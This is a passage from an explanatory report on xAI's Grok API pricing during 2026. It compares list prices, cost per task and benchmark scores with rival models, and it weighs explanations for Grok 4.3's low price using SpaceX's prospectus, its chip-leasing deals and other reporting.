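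Grok 4.20 customers then paid $6.25 for the job that had cost $12, without switching models. But xAI's page for the model now lists a context window of one million tokens, half the size at launch, so prompts longer than that no longer fit.

### Why "price cut" describes only part of May

CostBench recorded the change in xAI's price range as a 91.67% decrease because it compared the highest price on each date. The lowest price rose to 6.25 times its previous level. Both figures are correct, and a customer's view of the May changes would have depended on whether they had been using xAI's most expensive or cheapest models.

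The retirement itself did not lower any prices. The redirect moved customers of Grok 3 and Grok 4 to Grok 4.3's lower prices, but they could have had those prices since 30 April by changing the model name in their software. Customers of the Fast models could have kept their low prices if xAI had not retired those models.

Whether xAI's customers paid more or less overall depends on how much they had used each model. On the three-to-one job, a Grok 4 customer saved $17.75 and a Grok 4.20 customer saved $5.75, while a Grok 4.1 Fast customer paid $5.15 more. The saving on one Grok 4 job therefore offset the increase on about 3.4 Fast jobs, but the saving on one Grok 4.20 job offset the increase on only about 1.1. If most flagship customers had already moved to Grok 4.20, total bills would have risen once customers used the Fast models slightly more than the flagship. That level of use is plausible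 because xAI had designed and priced the Fast models for heavy use, although some Fast customers will have left instead of paying more.

The launch of Grok 4.3 lowered prices for customers who needed xAI's best model, but those who had chosen xAI because it was cheap faced a large price increase in May.

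## Explanations of xAI's low prices and the money behind them

xAI probably priced Grok 4.3 low because it had a weak position in the market and little to lose from a cut. SpaceX's accounts suggest that the API brought in very little money before the launch. The AI business as a whole lost $6.4 billion in 2025, mostly on developing models. Its revenue jumped in 2026 mainly because SpaceX had begun renting computing capacity to other AI companies.

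### How commentators read the strategy

VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* called the release a "calculated bet" that customers would choose a very cheap model that is strong in a few fields over a good all-rounder. It described legal and financial companies as the natural buyers. That fits the test results, but xAI recommended the model to all developers, so it may not have specialised the model deliberately.

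The Decoder summed up the launch as "much lower prices, mid-tier benchmark scores" and did not suggest why xAI had cut its prices.

Bindu Reddy, who runs the business software company Abacus AI, wrote on X that Grok 4.3 was "as smart as Sonnet 4.6 and 5x cheaper and faster", VentureBeat reported. Grok 4.3 scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, which supports the claim about intelligence. The price claim is roughly right if Sonnet 4.6 cost the same as Sonnet 4, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A million of each would then cost $18 on Sonnet and $3.75 on Grok, a ratio of 4.8. With three input tokens for every output token, the ratio would be 3.8.

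On 2 May, S5 Labs (2026), a company blog, counted three price cuts in twelve months and concluded that xAI was competing on cost and consumer products instead of top scores. Two weeks later, xAI withdrew its cheapest models, which a company trying to be the cheapest would be unlikely to do.

The harshest assessment came from PitchBook, an investment-research firm. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, called Grok the best value on paper but "the worst place to build". The note dates from July and covers Grok 4.5, which cost $2/$6, but its main argument, that failures can cancel out the saving from cheap tokens, applies to any cheap model. Rolfes takes a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and puts the cost of each failure at $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. The average cost of a completed task is then:

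(cost of one attempt + $17 × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

Claude Opus 4.8 costs 60 cents per attempt and, at Rolfes's assumed 90% success rate, $2.56 per completed task. An attempt on Grok 4.3 would cost 10.5 cents. A completed task would cost $2.01 if Grok also succeeded 90% of the time, but $5.81 if it succeeded 75% of the time. Grok would need to succeed about 87.5% of the time to match Opus's cost per completed task. Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them, so the calculation doesn't show whether Grok was reliable enough to match that cost.

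Rolfes also objected that xAI had no workplace product through which to sell its models, but this was already becoming less true. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes an option to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that Cursor was contributing to SpaceX's AI revenue by October. Given these sums, Cursor looks like a far more serious attempt to win developers than the API price cut.

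### What the AI business earned and spent

SpaceX reports xAI and the social network X together as its AI segment.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | $1.56 billion | $5.63 billion |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | $6.36 billion | $12.73 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82 billion | $2.47 billion | $7.72 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $1.26 billion | $15.83 billion |

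The figures up to March come from SpaceX's prospectus. The next quarter's revenue comes from Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, the loss from Fortune (2026) and the capital spending from SiliconANGLE (2026).

Advertising on X brought in $1.84 billion of the segment's 2025 revenue. The other $1.36 billion came from subscriptions to X and Grok, licences to use X's data, and the API, so AI models accounted for at most 42% of the total, and probably much less. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that the whole segment had about a third less revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone had in the quarter before Musk bought it.

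The prospectus doesn't give a figure for API revenue, but its breakdown of the segment's growth suggests that it was small. Revenue other than advertising rose by $465 million in 2025. Subscriptions contributed $365 million and data licences $88 million, which leaves about $12 million for the API and anything else. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier, leaves $2 million. API sales could have been higher if SpaceX counted some of them as subscriptions, or if they were already substantial in 2024. Otherwise, the API probably made up less than 1% of the segment's revenue.

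The price cut is easier to understand because xAI was giving up part of a very small income, and a modest number of new customers could have made up the loss.

The segment's losses came mainly from developing models. It spent $5.06 billion on research and development in 2025, including the training of Grok. Its cost of revenue, which covers the data centres that serve customers and items such as payments to people who post on X, was $2.18 billion. Without that cost, the segment would still have lost about $4.2 billion.

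Rolfes cites the loss of more than $6 billion as a sign of xAI's broken economics. The loss shows that xAI was spending far more than it earned, but it is little evidence of whether each request made or lost money. The note also lists the segment's annual recurring revenue, or income from continuing customers such as subscribers, as $3.2 billion. That figure matches the segment's total 2025 revenue, including advertising.

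### Renting chips to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic will pay reduced fees in May and June 2026, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month* reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for at least 110,000 Nvidia chips. Like Anthropic, Google can leave the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed the Google deal on 5 June, two days after the prospectus, according to INDmoney's *How SpaceX’s AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal*, so the Google figures here come from press reports rather than the prospectus, which is the source for the Anthropic figures.

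Anthropic's rent works out to about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour. Google's is up to $8,360 a month, or $11.46 an hour. Both fees also cover other equipment, such as ordinary processors and memory. Google may be getting newer chips, which would explain some of the difference.

Rent soon made up most of the segment's revenue. Engadget reported that SpaceX credited the second-quarter growth mainly to these agreements. In the third quarter the segment's revenue reached $7.6 billion, according to Gerut, and three months of Anthropic's full rent would account for about half of that. The technology research firm Futurum wrote in *SpaceX S-1* that the Anthropic deal had made SpaceX "a major hyperscale landlord", meaning it now rented out computing on the scale of the largest cloud companies. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that management expected this business to remain the biggest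 source of growth in the near term.

Anthropic pays SpaceX about $12 million in rent every seven hours, which equals the estimated growth in API revenue for all of 2025. To match that rent with sales of Grok 4.3, xAI would have to sell 200 million of the three-to-one jobs a month, or 800 trillion tokens.

### A weaker model has to sell for less

If this explanation is right, xAI's prices should have followed its models' standing against rivals, and they broadly did. xAI charged the most for Grok 4, which led the Intelligence Index at its launch, and less for Grok 4.20, which didn't. Grok 4.3 scored higher than Grok 4.20, but OpenAI and Anthropic had moved further ahead by then, and it ranked eighth in The Decoder's chart. The price went back up when xAI released the stronger Grok 4.5 in July.

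But Grok 4.3 was also cheap for a model of its ability. Kimi K2.6 scored one point more and cost 2.4 times as much to run. Reddy's comparison with Sonnet 4.6 also supports this, because a model as good as its rival shouldn't need to cost only a fifth as much.

xAI's reputation could account for some of the remaining gap. VentureBeat still expected some businesses to hesitate over past scandals, which by then included Grok's generation of sexualised deepfakes. It also reported that all ten of Musk's original co-founders had left xAI, along with dozens of researchers. A company choosing between two equally capable models has good reason to prefer the more stable supplier unless the other one offers a discount. This is plausible, but there is no direct measure of how large a discount customers wanted.

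### Spare capacity makes extra requests cheap

Once a company has bought its chips, an idle one costs nearly as much as a busy one. A price too low to pay for new chips can therefore still be worthwhile, because any revenue above the cost of the extra electricity is a gain. A record of how busy xAI's chips were in April would be the best evidence of whether this applies to xAI, but the prospectus gives only the installed capacity, about one gigawatt at the end of March, and no utilisation rate, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney noted.

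The Anthropic lease is good indirect evidence that xAI had spare chips when it cut the price. The companies announced the deal six days after Grok 4.3 reached developers, and SpaceX told investors that it still had enough capacity for its own models.

But the same lease weakens the case for selling requests cheaply. If SpaceX can rent a chip to Anthropic for $5.27 an hour, it gives up about that much by using the chip for Grok. On the three-to-one job, each million output tokens brings in $6.25, including the charge for input. A chip would therefore have to generate about 840,000 output tokens an hour, or 234 a second, to match the rent. At Grok 4.20's launch prices, 122 a second would have been enough.

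Grok 4.3 generates about 100 tokens a second for each user, according to The Decoder, so a chip would need to work on an average of 2.3 answers at once, day and night. The chip also has to read the prompts, which raises the requirement. If input costs a third as much as output, as Erdil estimates, the chip would spend half its time reading and need to handle nearly five answers at once in the other half. Providers routinely process many requests together, so a busy service may manage this, but one with few customers at night would struggle to match the rent.

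A narrower version of the spare-capacity explanation is still plausible. xAI needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and it can't rent chips that sit idle overnight to a customer who wants them all month. Low-priced requests could fill those idle hours. But the obvious way to attract them is a large discount on work that can wait, and xAI's batch discount for Grok 4.3 is much smaller than OpenAI's or Google's.

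xAI's pricing after the deal is also hard to square with this explanation. Renting out the spare chips should have pushed prices up. The withdrawal of the Fast models did raise xAI's lowest price nine days after the announcement, but Grok 4.3 stayed at $1.25/$2.50, and xAI cut Grok 4.20 to the same price, probably after the deal.

The opportunity cost could also fall again. INDmoney reported that a Google spokesperson called its agreement "short-term" and the chips "bridge capacity". If Google or Anthropic gave notice and SpaceX couldn't find another tenant, SpaceX would have many idle chips and a stronger reason to sell requests cheaply.

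### The model may be cheaper to run

The prospectus makes low costs central to SpaceX's AI plans. SpaceX divides the cost of a token into the model, the computing hardware and the energy, and expects an advantage in the last two. Much of that advantage is still to come, because it depends on SpaceX making its own chips and launching solar-powered data centres into orbit, which it hopes to start doing as early as 2028. SpaceX also says it already gets more tokens out of each chip by designing its software and hardware together, but the prospectus gives no cost per token for Grok 4.3.

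Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing put the cost of building the first two clusters of SpaceX's Colossus II data centre at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar calculates that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in less than a month.

That calculation almost certainly leaves out the chips. At $2.7 million per megawatt, a full gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion, but the AI segment's capital spending between the start of 2024 and March 2026 was $26.1 billion. Repaying that would take about 21 months of Anthropic's rent, before any running costs. Cheap construction helps, but it affects only a small part of the total. It also can't explain why Grok 4.3 cost less than Grok 4.20 if xAI ran both models in the same data centres.

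A smaller or more efficient model could explain the low price. VentureBeat described Grok 4.3 as a new base model, but xAI has not disclosed its size. Within three weeks of the launch, xAI also cut the price of the older Grok 4.20 to match, which suggests there was another reason for the low prices. Halving Grok 4.20's context window may have saved some money, but customers with prompts of ordinary length got the lower price too.

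Amazon's prices are the best sign that Grok 4.3 is cheap to serve. According to AWS, the model runs on Mantle, Amazon's own software for serving models. Amazon charges the same standard price as xAI, and half that, or $1.25 per million output tokens, for work that isn't urgent. It has to cover its hardware from the lower price and presumably pay xAI a share. Amazon might accept a loss to attract customers to its cloud service, or use this work to fill idle chips, but it has less reason than xAI to subsidise Grok.

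### Prices below cost may be buying customers

Rolfes argues that the cheapest models on the market sell below the cost of serving them. He estimates this cost at $6 to $8 per million output tokens for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and uses the midpoint of $7. Grok 4.5's output price was $6, which gives an estimated margin of 1 − 7 ÷ 6, or −17%. Rolfes's note doesn't cover Grok 4.3, but the same method would give a margin of −180% at its output price of $2.50.

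The method counts revenue from output only. Rolfes' own example task has five input tokens for each output token, and customers pay for those as well. The result for Grok 4.3 depends on what the $7 covers:

| Assumption | Grok 4.3's margin | Grok 4.5's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rolfes' method: $7 for output, input ignored | −180% | −17% |
| $7 covers the output and the five million input tokens that go with it | 20% | 56% |
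| $7 for output, and a third as much for each million input tokens | −113% | −17% |

Both models make money if the $7 estimate includes the cost of input, and lose money if it doesn't. Rolfes doesn't show how the estimate was derived, so readers can't tell from the note whether it includes input.

Rolfes also applies the same estimate of $7 per million output tokens to every model, from Meta's cheap Muse Spark 1.1 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, although serving costs vary a great deal with a model's size. Erdil's figures for Llama 3 70B imply a cost of about $0.65, less than a tenth of Rolfes' estimate. Grok 4.3 may well need more computing per token than Llama, but at its price of $2.50, it could need almost four times as much as Llama before xAI lost money on its output.

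Another of Rolfes' figures suggests that xAI could have afforded the cut. Rolfes says that serving costs fall by a factor of two to three with each generation of models, so a larger price cut must be a subsidy. From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3, xAI cut the output price by a factor of 2.4 and the input price by a factor of 1.6. If Grok 4.20 covered its serving costs and those costs fell by the typical amount with Grok 4.3, the new model would have covered its costs too.

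SpaceX was willing to lose money on AI. In its prospectus, the company says it puts speed, capacity and technological leadership ahead of profit margins in the near term, and describes a cycle in which cheaper tokens lead to better models and more users. Serving costs for Grok 4.3 would show whether xAI was selling API access at a loss. In May, xAI gave users of its cheapest models less than ten days' notice of a price more than five times as high, which suggests that taking losses to gain customers wasn't a priority.

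### Growth before the stock-market listing

xAI may have cut the price to help SpaceX's share offering, which followed soon after. The cut came on 30 April, SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), and its shares began trading on 12 June. SpaceX planned to raise about $75 billion, so it had a strong reason to make its AI business look successful.

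But a price cut at the end of April came too late to improve the results investors saw. The prospectus gives revenue, users and subscribers only up to 31 March, and it gives no figure for API revenue. To impress investors with API growth, xAI would have needed to cut prices months earlier and publish the results.

The prospectus names Grok 4.3 as the latest product of "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry", so launching it before the listing may have helped SpaceX. That was a reason to release a new model, but not to make it cheap. The Anthropic deal was much better news for investors, and SpaceX could state the deal's value in the prospectus.

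### Whether the price won customers

There is little evidence on whether the price cut won customers. The best evidence would be the number of tokens developers bought before and after the cut, or a survey of businesses that had switched, but SpaceX's prospectus includes neither. It says that SpaceX believes its API and business products "will be attractive" and expects to win customers. The prospectus is much more specific about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, stating that no business customer spending more than $750,000 a year has chosen to leave since 2023. SpaceX would probably have included a similar figure for Grok if it had a good one.

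Other figures show growth, but for different products. Subscriptions to SuperGrok, the paid monthly plans for the chat app, rose from about 0.9 million in December 2025 to 1.9 million in March 2026. That growth came before Grok 4.3, and the later figure includes a new plan, SuperGrok Lite. ICT Business attributed the AI segment's second-quarter growth to computing contracts and subscriptions, and didn't mention the API.

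Amazon's decision to sell Grok 4.3 shows that it expected some demand. It also let businesses buy the model through a supplier they already used, which may have mattered more to large companies than the price. OpenRouter praised the model's "large jump in agentic performance" at a lower price, but it earns money when developers use the models it offers.

At the three-to-one mix, xAI's income from customers who had been paying Grok 4.20's launch prices would have fallen unless they nearly doubled their use. Some may have done so, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. Rolfes expected customers who came only for the price to leave whenever a competitor published a lower one, and several Chinese models were already cheaper in May.

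## Higher Grok prices and cheaper rivals from July to December 2026

SpaceXAI, as xAI now called itself, charged $2/$6 for Grok 4.5 in July and kept that price for Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. It could still advertise low cost because it compared these models with the most expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The advantage shrank as rivals cut their prices and newer Grok models used more tokens. By late September, a coding agent using the same number of tokens would have cost less on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol than on Grok 4.7.

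### The old price on worse terms

The prices of the later models come from Mem0 (2026), a company that sells memory software for AI agents.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, at launch | 10 March | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | 2,000,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April | $1.25 | $0.20 | $2.50 | 1,000,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 | 500,000 |
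| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | 500,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | 500,000 |

The input and output prices were the same as Grok 4.20's at launch, but cached input cost more and the context window was a quarter of the size. At the coding agents' mix, which is mostly cached input, a million tokens cost $0.50 on Grok 4.20, $0.59 on Grok 4.5 and $0.77 on Grok 4.6. The increase from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6 was more than 50%, which the headline prices don't show.

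Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) listed Grok 4.5's cached price as $0.50 on launch day, but the firm's August figure was $0.30, which matches Mem0's. Either SpaceXAI cut the price soon after the launch or the first figure was wrong.

All rates still doubled for prompts of 200,000 tokens or more. The software engineer Osmani warned that agents working on large codebases would often trigger those higher rates. The newer models also had no batch discount, which Mem0 lists only for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20. In 2025 xAI used the name "Fast" for its cheapest models, but Grok 4.7 Fast, available only in Cursor and xAI's own coding tool, Grok Build, costs twice as much as the ordinary version.

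Customers could avoid the increase by staying on Grok 4.3, which remained on sale at $1.25/$2.50. Those who switched to Grok 4.5 paid $12 for the three-to-one job instead of $6.25, an increase of 92%.

### Cheap next to the best models

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk introduced Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". He was comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Opus rather than with the Chinese and small American models that had been closest to Grok 4.3 in price. The company's sales page on Amazon's marketplace, AWS's *Grok 4.5*, advertises the "highest intelligence per unit of time and cost".

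The table compares Grok 4.5 with other models in July. The scores and costs per task are from version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, mostly taken from Artificial Analysis (2026). The list prices come mainly from SiliconANGLE (2026), Quartz (2026) and Rolfes, and the DeepSeek figures come from Willison.

| Model | List price | Three-to-one job | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | $80.00 | 60 | $2.75 |
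| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $45.00 | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $3/$15 | $24.00 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | $40.00 | 56 | $1.80 |
| **Grok 4.5** | $2/$6 | **$12.00** | **54** | **$0.31** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | $9.00 | 51 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | $1.25/$4.25 | $8.00 | 51 | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.14/$0.27 | $0.69 | 50 | about $0.03 |

Grok 4.5 scored two points lower than Opus 4.8 and cost 83% less per task, so Musk's comparison was reasonable. He could not reasonably have made the same comparison with Grok 4.3, which scored only 38 on this version of the index. SpaceXAI had nearly doubled its price, but the new model was much better.

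Part of the saving comes from lower token use. Grok 4.5 generated about 14,000 output tokens per task, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis. As a coding agent, it matched GPT-5.5's score at $2.49 per task, about half of GPT-5.5's $5.07.

The claim on Amazon's marketplace is much weaker, because it leaves out the models at the bottom of the table. Customers who could accept a slightly less capable model had little reason to pay for Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna scored three points lower than Grok 4.5 and cost about a third less. On 31 July, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, which scored four points lower than Grok 4.5 at about one eleventh of the cost.

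Grok 4.5 also gave more wrong answers than Grok 4.3 on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual questions. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 would get about 35 right and 16 wrong, and Grok 4.5 about 52 right and 26 wrong. Businesses that had chosen Grok 4.3 because it seldom made things up would have paid more for Grok 4.5, which did so more often.

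### Why Grok 4.3's score dropped to 38

Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, 23 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Grok 4.3's launch score of 53 is not comparable with these results because Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in June.

Grok 4.3 had done well on two of the tests that Artificial Analysis removed from its index. Artificial Analysis replaced the phone-company test, on which Grok 4.3 had scored 98%, with the harder banking test, and dropped the instruction-following test altogether.

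The change lowered Grok 4.3's score much more than its rivals' scores. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to about 55, so its lead over Grok 4.3 grew from seven points to about 17. The original DeepSeek V4 Flash had been six points behind Grok 4.3 in May, but it scored about 40 on the new version, two points ahead. If V4 Flash was still cheaper to run, Grok 4.3 was no longer on the Pareto frontier.

Grok 4.6 later lost ground in the same way. It was level with GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but in September it trailed Sol by 44 to 47 on version 4.3 of the index. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 on that version. By the start of December, Grok 4.6 scored 31 on version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on version 5, possibly in a slightly earlier revision, so its lead over Grok 4.6 had grown from nine points to 26.

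Harder tests may separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly, or SpaceXAI's training may have suited the older public tests. Between July and September, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, partly to stop developers from gaming the index. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### More tokens at the same price

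Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per index task, 2.7 times as much as Grok 4.5, although the list price had not changed. Artificial Analysis revised its method on 30 July but said the effect was slight, and Kimi K3's measured cost fell over the same period. The higher cached input price can't explain the increase either, because even a bill entirely for cached input would have risen by only 67%. Grok 4.6 must therefore have used many more tokens, probably at least 60% more.

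On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 still took only about 53 turns per task, while Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 5, took about 103 and used four times as many input tokens. Artificial Analysis remarked that keeping the list price flat between generations was unusual among leading models. The price per token did not change, but customers would have paid much more per completed task.

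Mem0 reports that Grok 4.7 used about 81,000 output tokens per index task at its highest reasoning effort, compared with about 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at the next setting down. The output alone therefore cost 49 cents per task instead of 22. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), a technology blog article, found that the total cost per task roughly doubled at the highest effort. The score rose two points, to 46.

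The extra tokens may have been worth paying for on difficult work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the new model works longer on hard tasks and checks its work more carefully. The company reports that the model's score on long tasks in a computer terminal rose from 20.3% to 38.0%, and that it scored 19.6% on a test of legal work, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Customers with easier work could choose a setting below the default, which is high but not the maximum.

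### OpenAI closes the price gap

SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models", and it cost less than half as much as either rival in its launch table. The three-to-one job cost $12 on Grok 4.7, $32 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $80 on Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in the same week at $2/$10, and Mem0 reports that it scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and one point higher than Grok 4.7.

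| Date in 2026 | OpenAI model | List price | Three-to-one job | Saving with Grok at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $45 | 73% |
| Early September | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $32 | 63% |
| Late September | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $16 | 25% |

Agents no longer saved money by using Grok. GPT-6 Sol's cached input cost $0.20, so a million tokens at the coding agents' mix cost $0.62, compared with $0.77 on Grok 4.7. A charge for writing to the cache would narrow that gap a little. GPT-6 Sol was also cheaper for prompts of 200,000 to 272,000 tokens, where Grok's doubled rates applied and OpenAI's surcharge did not.

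Prices fell at the bottom of the market too. OpenAI charged $0.10/$0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, or $0.80 for the three-to-one job. That was less than the $1.10 xAI had charged on Grok 4.1 Fast before withdrawing it in May, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash was cheaper still. SpaceXAI's cheapest text model, Grok Build 0.1, cost $5 for the same job.

Meta also competed on price. It followed Muse Spark 1.1 with Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis tested on 5 and 10 August, just before Grok 4.6 came out. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, four points more than Grok 4.6. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described price as "a decisive advantage for many users". Sonali Basak, an investment strategist at iCapital, told Axios that a company could succeed without having the best and most expensive model. This argument supported Grok, but it supported every cheaper rival at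 least as much.

### Off the frontier

Grok 4.6 was on the Pareto frontier of score against cost per task when it launched on 12 August, but it was no longer there when Artificial Analysis launched version 4.2 of the index on 4 September. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai made up the new frontier, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). SpaceXAI ranked fourth among AI companies by score, and its Grok 4.5 was on a different frontier, which compares scores with the number of output tokens.

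On version 4.3 of the benchmark, also in September, OpenAI held most of the frontier of score against cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that all five effort settings of GPT-6 Astra were on this frontier, at $0.82 to $3.26 per task. No Grok model was on it, although Astra's list price was $10/$50, five times Grok's for input and more than eight times for output.

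The December results help explain how GPT-6 Astra, an expensive model, could be cheaper to use than Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 at its highest effort scored 31 and cost $4.68 per task. Astra at low effort scored 43 and cost $1.42 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At those settings, Astra generated about an eighth as many output tokens as Grok over the whole index.

Input mattered even more to Grok's bill. Grok 4.6 read 4.55 billion input tokens and generated about 80 million output tokens. The output cost $479, and the input would have cost $2,275 even if every token had been cached, so input made up at least 83% of the bill. Astra read only 1.68 billion tokens, even at maximum effort. Its cached input cost $1 per million tokens, twice Grok's price, but Grok read 2.7 times as many tokens. Grok's low output price, its main advantage on the price list, had little effect on the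 cost of tasks like these.

These figures are for Grok 4.6, and Grok 4.7 would probably score somewhat higher. Customers with short prompts would also benefit more from Grok's low output price than the index shows. In September, Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, close to GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%.

### One subscription for Grok, Cursor and X

In October the company, by then called SpaceXSI, began selling Grok, Cursor and X Premium together. Smith's *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* covers this bundle. In September, according to Mem0, X Premium had cost $8 a month and SuperGrok $30, with Cursor charged separately.

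A combined subscription lets a company offer more for a monthly fee without lowering its API prices. It also suits models that use a lot of tokens, because extra reasoning tokens don't raise the customer's bill, at least until the customer reaches a usage limit. At Grok 4.7's API price, $30 buys only five million output tokens. The subscription could persuade programmers who already use Cursor to try Grok. It is much less useful to a business that runs a model inside its own software, because that business still needs the API and pays by the token.

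### Prices at the end of the year

Grok 4.7 still seems to have been xAI's newest flagship at the start of December. Artificial Analysis was directing Grok 4.6 users to it, which suggests that Grok 5 had not come out. CostBench's *All xAI Grok API Plans & Pricing* (2026) shows that Grok 4.3 was still on sale in October at its original price of $1.25/$2.50, with cached input at $0.20.

The table compares the latest listed prices of these models with those of their rivals. The Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The OpenAI prices are for its GPT-6 models, whose successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November. The agent column excludes charges for writing text to a cache or storing it there.

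| Model | List price | Cached input | Three-to-one job | 1 million tokens at the coding agents' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $1.25/$2.50 | $0.20 | $6.25 | $0.34 |
| **Grok 4.7** | $2/$6 | $0.50 | **$12.00** | **$0.77** |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.075 | $12.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.20 | $16.00 | $0.62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3/$15 | $0.15 | $24.00 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $32.00 | $1.06 |
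| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $1.00 | $80.00 | $3.10 |

Grok 4.7 costs half as much as Gemini 4 Neon for the three-to-one job but only about 4% less for the agent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs the same as Grok 4.7 for the three-to-one job and about half as much for the agent. SpaceXSI recommends Grok 4.7 for agents, but the model's cached price makes it relatively expensive for them.

Google's prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, by contrast, doubled when a promotion that had held them at $2/$10 ended on 30 November. The increase matters less than it looks for Carbon's customers because they can switch to the newer Neon, which scores slightly higher and costs about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

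Grok 4.7's list price is still far below those of the most expensive models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10/$50. Unless Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices sharply with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the three-to-one job still costs several times as much on those models as on Grok 4.7.

### What the return to $2/$6 suggests about Grok 4.3's price

SpaceXSI has not explained why it charged more for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, so its reasons can only be inferred from the prices and their timing. These best fit the idea that Grok 4.3 was cheap because it was weaker than its rivals. The company charged more as soon as it had a model near the top of the index and raised the cached price when Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's flagship, but it left Grok 4.3 at its old price.

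The increase also fits with Grok 4.3 having been cheap to run. According to Artificial Analysis, Musk disclosed that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. If he meant Grok 4.3, that model has about 500 billion. Grok 4.5's input price was 1.6 times Grok 4.3's and its output price 2.4 times, and these higher prices could reflect higher serving costs. But parameter counts are only a rough guide to serving costs, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

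SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a larger base model than Grok 4.6 but kept the same list price. If serving costs alone had set the price, it probably would have gone up. Competition better explains the flat price, since OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence for the other explanations is weaker, because SpaceXAI left Grok 4.3's price unchanged. Grok 4.5 came out at a higher price 26 days after SpaceX's shares began trading, which would fit the idea that Grok 4.3's low price was meant to help the listing. But SpaceXAI could then have raised Grok 4.3's price too. The unchanged price also counts against the idea that SpaceXAI was selling Grok 4.3 at a loss to win customers it could charge more later. The chip leases gave SpaceXAI less reason to sell requests cheaply, which fits the higher prices and missing batch discounts on the new models, but not the unchanged price of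 Grok 4.3.
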